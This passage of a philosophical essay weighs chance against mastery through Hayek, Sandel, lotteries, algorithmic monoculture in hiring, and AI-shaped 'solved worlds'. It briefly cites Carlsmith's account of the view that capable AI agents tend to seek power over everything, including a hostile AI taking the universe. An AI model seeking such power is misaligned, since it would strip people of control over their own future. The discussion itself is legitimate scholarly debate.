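| --- | --- | --- |
| The state, by one plan | Wrong, because no one knows which traits people will need | Wrong, because it seeks mastery |
| Parents, in a genetic supermarket | Acceptable, and a source of new knowledge | Wrong, because they seek mastery |
| Chance, because the law bans selection | Suspect, because it stops people from trying something better | Acceptable |

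They also disagree about the economy. Hayek wants to leave as much as possible to people's separate decisions, while Sandel thinks citizens should decide together where markets belong. So someone can share Hayek's reasons and welcome designed children, or share Sandel's and welcome a good deal of economic planning.

AI could produce a society that would satisfy Hayek but dismay Sandel. Suppose everyone had a personal agent that arranged her career, her friendships and her children's schooling to suit her own aims, and no central system coordinated the agents. The result would be a spontaneous order, but one full of people trying to master their own lives and their children's.

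### Cruelty that nobody planned

For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke. No ruler had planned the custom, and the Qing emperors failed to ban it in the seventeenth century. Parents did it because a girl with natural feet would struggle to marry well, so even a mother who hated the practice could harm her daughter by giving it up alone.

This is hard to reconcile with Hayek's presumption that an established social standard contributes in some way to preserving civilization. A custom can survive because anyone who abandons it is punished. Hayek does say we should test standards by letting them compete, but many generations of girls suffered before an alternative spread.

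The political scientist Gerry Mackie has described how footbinding ended. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave girls with natural feet someone to marry. In one rural district south of Beijing, 99% of girls had bound feet in 1889, and by 1919 practically none did.

Hayek could claim this as a success. He writes that the argument for liberty "is not an argument against organization", only against organizations that use coercion to stop others from trying to do better. The reformers organized without planning anyone else's life. This reply is good when nearly everyone would prefer to stop, but weaker when someone profits from the cruelty. Owners of British cotton mills had little reason to promise one another not to employ small children, and in 1833 Parliament barred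 most textile mills from employing children under nine. Hayek could accept such a law, because a general rule leaves people to make their own plans within it. But accepting it means that legislators have to judge some results of the unplanned order and deliberately correct them.

Parents using a genetic supermarket could fall into a similar trap. If taller people do better in job interviews, parents will want tall children, but each child gains only by being taller than others. When most parents select for height, the rest will feel that they have to, and nobody will be better off. Parents who wanted to stop could copy the Chinese reformers and promise one another not to select for it. An AI system might help them find enough willing families without choosing anything for them.

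## Keeping chance on purpose: lotteries and randomization

Parents who promise one another not to select for height are keeping chance on purpose. A lottery is a more open way of doing this, because somebody first decides that a draw will settle the matter. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, describes this as an intentional choice to decide by a nonintentional mechanism. People have at least four reasons to choose this way, and a lottery that suits one may not suit the others.

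### Four reasons to draw lots

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. The philosopher John Broome thinks a person has a claim to something when others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, and these patients have equal claims. On his view, fairness requires only that equal claims get equal treatment, so giving the kidney to neither would be perfectly fair. Broome accepts this in a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*. But that would waste the kidney, so he recommends a lottery. The loser will have had the same chance as the winner, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim.

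He also favours weighted lotteries, which give better odds to people with stronger claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that he gives no argument for this, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. A weighted lottery is easiest to defend when the difference between two claims is smaller than the likely error in measuring them.

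The political theorist Peter Stone also defends lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. An official who draws names from a hat can't favour his cousin. The draw keeps out good reasons too, so Stone recommends it only when keeping out the bad ones matters more, according to the review of *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He rejects Broome's idea of surrogate satisfaction, in which having a chance at a good, such as a kidney, is a consolation for not getting it. If it were, the loser should get a bigger chance than the winner, and no lottery can arrange that.

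Sandel wants lotteries to chasten the pride of people who succeed. The remaining reason is to stop many decision-makers from all making the same mistake. These reasons require different things:

| Reason for a lottery | What it requires | Could something else do the job? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal claims | Odds that match the claims | Sometimes, if people can share the good or take turns |
| Keeping out bad reasons | A draw that nobody can influence | Sometimes, such as judges who don't see names |
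| Chastening pride | Winners who know that luck chose them | Perhaps, if other reminders of luck work |
| Avoiding shared mistakes | Decision-makers whose errors differ | Yes, different methods of selection |

None of them requires randomness in the physicist's sense. Elster borrows an example from the seventeenth-century clergyman Thomas Gataker, in which two travellers who disagree about which road to take let the flight of the next bird decide. The bird's flight has causes, but neither traveller can predict or influence it. Darius and his rivals for the Persian throne chose a method that could be rigged. They agreed that the throne would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius had his horse taken there beforehand with a mare.

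### Ten employers and one model

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 70% of them. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

so about 28 people get no interview. If all ten employers use the same model, they reject the same 700 people. The employers hold 3,000 interviews either way, but with a shared model, 300 people have ten interviews each.

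Hedden and Raghavan point out that this does not make more people unemployed. If the ten employers have 300 jobs in total, 700 people will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model. Nobody can take ten jobs, so an employer whose offer is turned down will hire someone else. The 3% and 70% figures therefore describe interviews, and the contrast between them exaggerates the harm if only jobs matter.

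A shared model may still change who goes without a job, and for how long. If it underrates graduates of one college, they will be at a disadvantage with every employer that uses it, this year and next. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent model would respond to new qualifications, and that separate models can also leave the same people jobless year after year. Both points are true, but a new qualification does little for someone the model rejects because of her old college.

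*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games, covering 3.4 million people and 156 employers. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

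No applicant was rejected by all of the pymetrics models. When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Firms that buy language models from different companies may still reject many of the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which each of 20 firms let a randomly chosen language model rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

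Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced some of this agreement to post-training, when developers teach a model to behave as they want after it has learned from large amounts of text. They compared ten models before and after this stage, and the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The models agreed more partly because they had become better at matching skills to jobs, but eight of the ten also became less favorable to older applicants.

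### Randomizing a machine's choices

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that a single employer that hires only people who enjoy puns does not wrong the people it rejects, because they can apply elsewhere. If every employer used the same rule, it would shut those people out of a large part of life, which would need a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even help the employers.

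Creel and Hellman's remedy works because several models are often equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose ten applicants are qualified, and one model identifies all of them except Alice while another identifies all except Juan. Creel and Hellman would have each employer pick one of the models at random for each decision. Whichever model is picked, there is still a reason for each selection it makes. If Alice applies to ten employers, the chance that all ten use the model that misses her is one in 1,024.

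This doesn't work if every available model rejects Alice. Bone's team found that 17% of applicants were rejected by all ten models, so drawing among those models would not have helped them.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose a lottery among the people instead. They start from Broome's weighted lotteries but accept an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a draw. So they leave the strongest and weakest claims out of the lottery and randomize around the cut-off.

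For example, suppose 1,000 unemployed people want 250 places on a training programme, and a model predicts who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. The 125 people at highest predicted risk get places at once, and the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125. Jain and colleagues tested this method on Swiss data. When they picked the top quarter by predicted risk, about 63% of those picked did stay unemployed that long, and the partial lottery lowered this share by less than one percentage point. The researchers would not randomize criminal verdicts, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with other defendants.

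Shared mistakes also hurt employers. Hedden and Raghavan describe a mathematical model in which many firms use equally accurate algorithms with independent errors. As the number of firms grows, it becomes almost certain that only the best candidates get jobs, whereas if all the firms share one algorithm, its mistakes remain. But Hedden and Raghavan add that firms could get the same benefit by combining all the algorithms into one, if that proved practical. So the argument from shared mistakes supports variety, and a lottery is only one easy way to get some of it.

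### Research grants

Human judges have a similar problem near the cut-off. Nicholas Graves and colleagues estimated in 2011 that 9% of the proposals sent to Australia's main medical research funder would always win funding and 61% never would. The rest depended on chance variation in reviewers' scores, so for them the existing system already worked somewhat like a lottery, though it was expensive to run.

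Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by drawing lots among the applications that reviewers consider good enough. It has since reported more applications from ethnic-minority researchers and awards to a wider range of universities. These results fit Stone's argument, since a draw can't favour a famous university. But publicity about the change may also have encouraged new people to apply.

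New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for one type of grant since 2013. In a survey published in 2020, 63% of applicants who replied found this acceptable and 25% did not. Applicants who had won were more supportive. Most applicants said they had spent as much time on their proposals as they otherwise would have, so the lottery did little to reduce the effort wasted on losing bids.

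### Sandel's admissions lottery

In *The Tyranny of Merit*, Sandel proposes that universities such as Harvard and Stanford first remove the applicants who would struggle with the work, then choose among the rest by lottery. The lottery might have more than 20,000 entrants for about 2,000 places. Sandel thinks admissions officers can't reliably predict which eighteen-year-olds will achieve most. He also hopes a lottery would reduce the meritocratic pride of those who get in.

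Spencer (2020), in *Merit, justice and liberalism*, observes that winners who believe they earned everything never need to thank anyone. In The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*, Stone also argues for more random selection in college admissions, but he wants to keep bad reasons out of the decision, so his lottery would succeed even if the winners were arrogant.

The Netherlands has tried something close to Sandel's proposal. From the 1970s, a lottery decided which qualified school leavers could study medicine, and those with better exam grades had better odds, much as Broome recommends. In 1996 Meike Vernooij, whose average grade was 9.6 out of 10, lost for the third time. After a public outcry, the government guaranteed places to applicants with top grades. It abolished the lottery from 2017 and left selection to the universities. Critics then complained that selection favoured applicants from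 well-off or medical families, and since 2023 universities have been free to use lotteries again.

Both systems had drawbacks. In Rotterdam, where the university selected some medical students itself and took others by lottery, the selected students were less likely to drop out. Nadine Ketel and colleagues used the draws to estimate how much a place was worth. They found in 2016 that doctors earned at least 20% more than they would have in their next-best occupation, and almost 50% more 22 years after first entering the lottery. So a lottery may spare the losers some humiliation, but they still miss out on the higher earnings.

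There seems to be no good study of whether the Dutch winners were any humbler, and the best evidence comes from a laboratory. Joël Berger and colleagues reported in 2020 that overconfident people who became group leaders by winning a competition tended to claim more for themselves. This tendency was weaker when a draw among the best performers had picked the leader. The result supports Sandel, but the leaders held their posts only for the length of an experiment, and a Harvard graduate admitted by lottery would have decades to forget the draw.

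The evidence about losers is no better. Vernooij can't have found much comfort in losing by lot, since her grades gave her good reason to expect a place. Sandel's lottery might comfort the thousands who qualified for Harvard and lost the draw, because they could truthfully blame bad luck. But applicants rejected before the draw could no longer blame bad luck, and might feel worse than they do now.

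### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen by lot, to study a question and recommend what to do. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalizing abortion. The following year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But in 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that came out of another assembly's work, although the government had altered the wording. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. Its members later rated how well the government had taken their proposals into account at 3.3 out of 10 on average.

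These assemblies are only partly random, because most people invited decline, and organizers then balance the group by characteristics such as age and sex. A party or a rich donor would still find it hard to choose the members. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* concludes that random selection contributes most when it picks citizens as impartial guardians of a democracy, which is again Stone's reason. A member also can't claim that voters recognized her wisdom, which may please Sandel. But the Irish and French assemblies could only advise, so their members had less power than a minister, and so less to be proud of.

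### Two societies that run on lots

The political theorist Barbara Goodwin imagined a far more thorough scheme in her 1992 book *Justice by Lottery*. In her invented country of Aleatoria, a lottery regularly redistributes jobs, homes and incomes. Someone who has a good job knows that she got it by chance and may lose it at the next draw. This would be very effective against pride. But Elster notes that lotteries make long-term planning impossible, and a woman who wants to spend thirty years studying one species of beetle would have little hope of doing so. In Habermas's terms, she could hardly be the author of her own life if a lottery kept changing it.

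In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Lottery in Babylon" (1941), an ordinary lottery adds penalties to its prizes and eventually becomes secret and compulsory. Its draws can make someone an official or a slave. The Company that runs it works so quietly that some people doubt it exists. When a Babylonian has an accident, he can't tell whether the Company arranged it, and the lottery has spread so far that it makes no difference to him whether anyone runs it.

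The Babylonians have little reason to be proud, but also little reason to try. If Sandel wants people to recognize luck and still take responsibility for their lives, he needs lotteries to decide a few things and effort and judgement to decide most others.

### Is a lottery another form of mastery?

Kahane argues that trying to preserve chance defeats itself. Someone who chooses to keep chance is still choosing, "even if at a second-order level", and only complete passivity would fully respect the unbidden.

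He is right that a lottery is an exercise of control, but the person who decides to hold one doesn't control who wins. A referee who tosses a coin before a football match decides that the coin will settle which team kicks off, but she doesn't choose the team. Sandel worries about people who insist on getting the result they want, and a fair draw prevents whoever runs it from choosing the result. Sandel also objected only to "unbridled" mastery, so he doesn't have to recommend passivity.

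Kahane's objection has more force against people who design the odds. Elster reports that in Georgia's 1832 land lottery, most citizens had one chance, while orphans and Revolutionary War veterans had two. An AI system could adjust each person's odds so precisely that the organizers would know almost exactly what mix of people would win. The group of winners would then be as planned as one picked by a committee, even though each winner would still be lucky.

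### A lottery that people can switch off

The Moravians did not have this problem, because they thought the choice was God's. Church elders drew slips that said yes or no, and a blank slip meant they should wait. Drawing again because they disliked the answer would have been disobedience. Gataker, who approved of using lots to settle ordinary questions, denied that the results showed God's particular will. In 1818 the Moravians stopped requiring most members to submit their marriages to the lot. So they too could end the practice, although for decades many of them would not have thought so.

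A secular lottery is easier to abandon, and people are most tempted to abandon it when the result looks wrong. The Dutch government changed its rules after one outstanding student had repeatedly lost the draw. That may have been sensible, but people who keep a lottery only while they like its results are not learning to accept what they didn't choose.

People chosen by lottery can still learn that they were lucky, because their luck depends only on how the draw chose them. A student who wins a university place by lot has the same reason for modesty whether the lottery is permanent or the university could abolish it next year, because she can't redraw. The university's leaders may learn nothing from the lottery, because they can end it.

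Parents who chose a lottery would be exercising control and giving it up at once. For example, a couple going through IVF might ask the clinic to transfer one of their healthy embryos at random and delete the polygenic scores. They could change their minds until the transfer, but not afterwards. Kahane could call this second-order mastery, yet they would have a child whose traits they did not pick and could not compare with those of the other embryos. They would already need some of Sandel's humility to agree to this, since parents who lack it will ask for the scores. The lottery would therefore be more a sign of that humility than a way of acquiring it.

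## Whether anything is a gift in a world AI can perfect

A couple who delete their embryos' polygenic scores give up only a little control, because the scores gave them little information. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers the other extreme, a "solved world" where technology can give people nearly anything they ask for. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Human effort is then unnecessary for any practical purpose, and human nature becomes "fully malleable".

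Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks a richer culture of leisure could make up for it. The larger problem is "deep redundancy", in which even the things people do for themselves lose their practical point. People have no need to jog if tiny robots condition their muscles while they sleep, or to study Italian if an AI can write it into their brains.

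Bostrom compares thinking about such a world to running a particle accelerator, because the extreme conditions help us study what our values are made of. A solved world is a good test of Sandel's objection to mastery in particular, because mastery there could be both safe and open to everyone.

### The Pharmacy of the Future

In 2007 the philosopher David Owens imagined a scene from a solved world, which Danaher retells in *Hyperagency and the Good Life* (2014). A customer is tormented by an irrational belief that her partner is cheating. The pharmacist offers her Credon, which would make her trust her partner. But he may cheat one day, so she might do better with Libermine, which would stop her from minding if he did. Or she could take Solox, which would remove much of her need to depend on anyone and let her enjoy a string of casual relationships.

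Owens thinks the pharmacist offers "more choice than you can think of any grounds for making". To pick a drug, the customer has to know what she wants, but the drugs can change what she wants. He concludes that an agent needs some fixed points, and complete hyperagency would remove them.

Danaher replies that she already wanted to keep her partner, so she will ignore Solox. A drug that created a craving for chocolate milk would not confuse someone who has no interest in it. He also cites a 2010 analysis of 50 studies in which extra options had almost no effect on average. But the results varied more than chance would explain, and people who insisted on the best option suffered more than people who looked for a good enough one.

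Danaher seems right that the customer can choose, because she can judge each desire by the others without questioning them all at once. But the result may depend on where she starts. Her love for her partner would lead her to take Credon and keep him, while her wish never to be hurt would lead her to take Solox, after which she wouldn't miss him. Either choice would look right to her afterwards. This is less alarming than Owens suggests, because people already begin with desires they did not choose. It also means that even a customer who could change everything about herself would base her first change on something she was given.

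Danaher adds that some moral standards hold regardless of what anyone desires, so a desire to murder would not become worth satisfying just because a drug had produced it. Such standards rule out some desires, but they permit both a long marriage and a series of short romances. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that many choices have no single best answer. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the best possible career for her. He thinks people express and develop their characters by choosing among such options, and that the "optimizing mindset" common among computer scientists and economists misses this. If he is right, there might be no single best drug for an AI to find for the customer.

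Danaher goes further and argues that hyperagency could make life more meaningful. On one theory he uses, a person lives well by bringing about good things in the world, and an enhanced doctor could do more of this by curing more patients. The argument works for Owens's pharmacy, but in a solved world machines would already have cured the patients.

### Games, rituals and places without rescue

Bostrom has several answers for people who would find such a life pointless. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, arranges them by how strict a person is about cheating. Someone who rejects only artificial bliss can spend centuries appreciating art. Someone who wants the possibility of failure can play games or climb Everest. A machine could carry her to the summit, but climbers already regard taking a helicopter as cheating and still choose to climb.

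Someone who wants to make a difference to other people is harder to satisfy. One person could pledge to be sad unless another reaches a summit, but Alexander finds this gimmicky. Rituals work better, because no machine can fast on a believer's behalf on Yom Kippur, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, the medal would go to whichever gifted athlete never missed a session. He prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing, setting aside zones where the machines don't operate and a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die.

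But suppose she shouts that she has changed her mind. If an AI rescues her, the danger was never quite real. If it refuses, it lets her die for a wish she no longer has. A limit she can lift at any moment is still up to her, so to make it real she has to bind herself beforehand, and someone else has to hold her to it.

Another of Bostrom's answers needs no artificial limits. Hammerton reports that Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce value in the world. People in a solved world couldn't do this. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for them to love and appreciate what is good, which they could do better than we can.

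This brings Bostrom surprisingly close to Sandel, who wants people to have something to "affirm or behold" outside their own will. Hauskeller treated Bostrom's remark about Mozart and Muzak as a case of ingratitude, yet here Bostrom makes appreciation a main source of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would compensate for a loss of meaning. Another problem is that if human nature is malleable, an AI could install the appreciation too, and the installed gratitude would prove as little as the laundry lover's approval of her makers.

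### If people direct the AI

If people keep control and the AI does whatever they ask, their mastery is complete and Sandel's worry is at its strongest. The failed tennis player who wants a champion for a son gets one, without the disappointing afternoons on the court that would have taught him that the boy has a will of his own.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the attraction of such control in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) The attraction begins with a distrust of nature, which Carlsmith partly shares. If neither evolution nor the market cares about us, perhaps somebody with good values should take charge. Alexander concluded that the only way to protect human values from endless competition was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe".

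Carlsmith considers a simplified version of the view held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which nearly any capable agent will want power over everything. He points out that people who accept this view can't fault a hostile AI for trying to take the whole universe, since they would like humans to have it instead. They can object only that the wrong values would win.

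Most people would probably object to the grasping as well, and they are wary of would-be dictators who mean well. This gives Sandel some support that doesn't depend on the idea of a gift. A defender of control can correctly answer that aims matter, since seeking power to cure malaria is different from seeking it to enslave people. But the aim of curing malaria justifies only as much power as the cure needs.

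Carlsmith's essay *On green* uses a colour from the card game Magic: The Gathering to stand for respect for nature and acceptance of what comes. It considers three familiar reasons for holding back from control: we may not know enough, we may be too weak to succeed, or we may violate someone's rights. Better technology would weaken the first two. Carlsmith asks, "What is love if you can design your lover?" He thinks another reason would remain, because people enjoy meeting things they have not mastered, as in friendship, surfing or being carried along by music.

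Carlsmith retells an old story in which God had complete control and gave it up, creating free beings who could reject him, because otherwise there would have been no one to love. But Carlsmith doubts that the makers of AI could do the same, because they must either choose a new being's values or leave them to some other process, such as a random number generator.

This doesn't make Carlsmith a conservative. He expects the best futures to be far better than the present, and warns that the wrong sort of reverence for nature could lead us "catastrophically astray". He too likes the image of a garden, but his gardener sows and weeds, then enjoys whatever comes up.

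In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a free and abundant society could miss most of the value within its reach because of a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. If so, leaving much of the future unplanned looks risky. Tasioulas would presumably answer that there are many kinds of good life and no single scale on which to rank them, so a society could fall short of the best future by someone's measure without having failed. That answer works for the choice between teaching and surgery, but it doesn't justify mistreating digital minds.

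### If the AI directs

If the AI decided what people receive, and decided well, they would again live with much that they did not choose. Sandel has come close to this case in his remarks on AI, though mostly by asking questions. According to Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024), he told an audience that worries about lost jobs, bias, privacy and the decay of democracy were familiar. He wanted to discuss whether technology would change what it means to be human.

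Sandel approached the question much as he had approached enhancement, by removing the obvious objections to see what was left. In a video, the actor Michael B. Jordan told him it would be wrong to bring back Sidney Poitier with AI because Poitier had not agreed. Sandel asked what Jordan would think if Poitier had agreed. Jordan was still troubled, and finally said the result would lack authenticity. With enhancement, the objection Sandel was left with was that it showed a lack of respect for life as a gift. The *Gazette* does not report him giving a similar answer about AI.

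The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* also calls for more attention to what it means to be human. It refers to the magazine's earlier proposal for a presidential council on AI, modelled on the bioethics council that Kass led, and notes that the White House has not created one.

Sandel's last question to the Harvard audience was whether they would rather trust a dating app or their mother to find them a partner. Over dinner afterwards, one student said that letting an AI know so much about a person's inner life would give it a power like God's. The comparison matters because critics complained that Sandel's gifts had no giver, and a world directed by an AI has one.

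Hauskeller's conditions for a gift rule out anything the receiver could demand, so whether an AI's benefits can be gifts depends on who the AI answers to. Suppose it develops a drug for a woman with cancer. If citizens paid for the system and instructed it to look after them, she can claim the drug as she would claim a pension. If the AI acts on aims of its own, she has no claim to the drug. That makes the drug more like a gift, but it also leaves her without recourse if the AI stops supplying it.

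### A child, a citizen and a pet

Dependence is not always degrading. Children, citizens and pets all rely on someone more powerful, but on different terms:

| Who depends? | Can they refuse what they are given? | Does the dependence end? | Do they help to decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child | More as she grows | Usually | More as she grows |
| A citizen | Some of it | No | Yes, by voting |
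| A pet | Hardly ever | No | No |

Carlsmith suggests that humans would be "as children" beside a vastly older and wiser intelligence. He hopes we would be like children who respect adults but have some backbone, and who soon grow up. Growing up would be the difficult part, because people could do it only if the AI helped them become roughly as capable as itself or left them decisions they could manage without it.

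A citizen never outgrows her need for courts and power stations, but she has a right to them and a say in how they work. Sandel cares most about the say, and in *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State*, an interview with Gardels (2026), he defines freedom as having "a meaningful say in shaping the collective destiny". He contrasts this with the consumer's freedom to pick whatever she likes. By his definition, people could get everything they wanted from an AI and still be unfree.

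Tasioulas also thinks participation is part of living well. He rejects any theory on which a government could make people flourish by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. But many people might settle for less participation. He mentions a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI.

A well-kept dog is safe and loved, and may be happier than its owner. But it will never become independent or vote, and people bred its ancestors to be content with this. Its owner may be generous, but the dog can't question his decisions, such as having it neutered.

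In a story from Bostrom's book, which Alexander retells, a rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees connect it to an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character asks what the trustees should have done if, early on, the heater had asked to be disconnected and remain a heater.

A benefactor who overrules such a request from an adult is treating her as a child or a pet. Someone who offers a present normally accepts "no, thank you", so she could find out how far the AI's benefits are gifts by turning one down. A brain implant is a gift if she can refuse it and still find a doctor and a place to live, but it is closer to a condition of survival if refusing would leave her destitute.

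People can hand some decisions to AI and keep others. Tasioulas points out that a cancer patient may not care whether a human or a machine makes the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. But a defendant has reason to care who sentences him, even if a machine would be less biased, because a judge is a fellow citizen who has to answer for the decision. A society could let AI direct its hospitals and keep human judges in its courts. Its people would then receive much that they had not chosen without becoming like pets.

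### What would still be beyond control

Whoever directs the AI, some things would resist it:

- **Physical limits.** As far as anyone knows, no technology could send a message faster than light or prevent the heat death of the universe.
- **Logic.** Two players can't both win the same final, and two women can't each be the only love of the same man.
- **The past.** Danaher suggests that drugs could dull painful memories. A man who missed his father's death might take one and stop grieving over it, but he would still not have been there.
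- **Other people's wills.** A stranger can find a woman dull however clever her AI is.

Together these limits make complete mastery impossible, so humility would still be an accurate view of our power. That may not be enough to make anyone humble, as Hauskeller argued against Buchanan. People won't become modest in daily life by thinking about the heat death of the universe. The past and the logic of competition come up more often, but they cannot respond to us.

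Other people resist our control every day, and Kahane thought their wills taught parents openness. In a solved world, though, theirs is the only resistance on the list that technology could remove. If human nature is fully malleable, a man could have his wife altered to agree with him, or order a companion designed to agree from the start. Other people's wills would stay beyond his control only if he chose to leave them alone, or if the law or the AI stopped him. He would already need some humility to make that choice, and the ease of living with a companion designed to adore him would make it harder.
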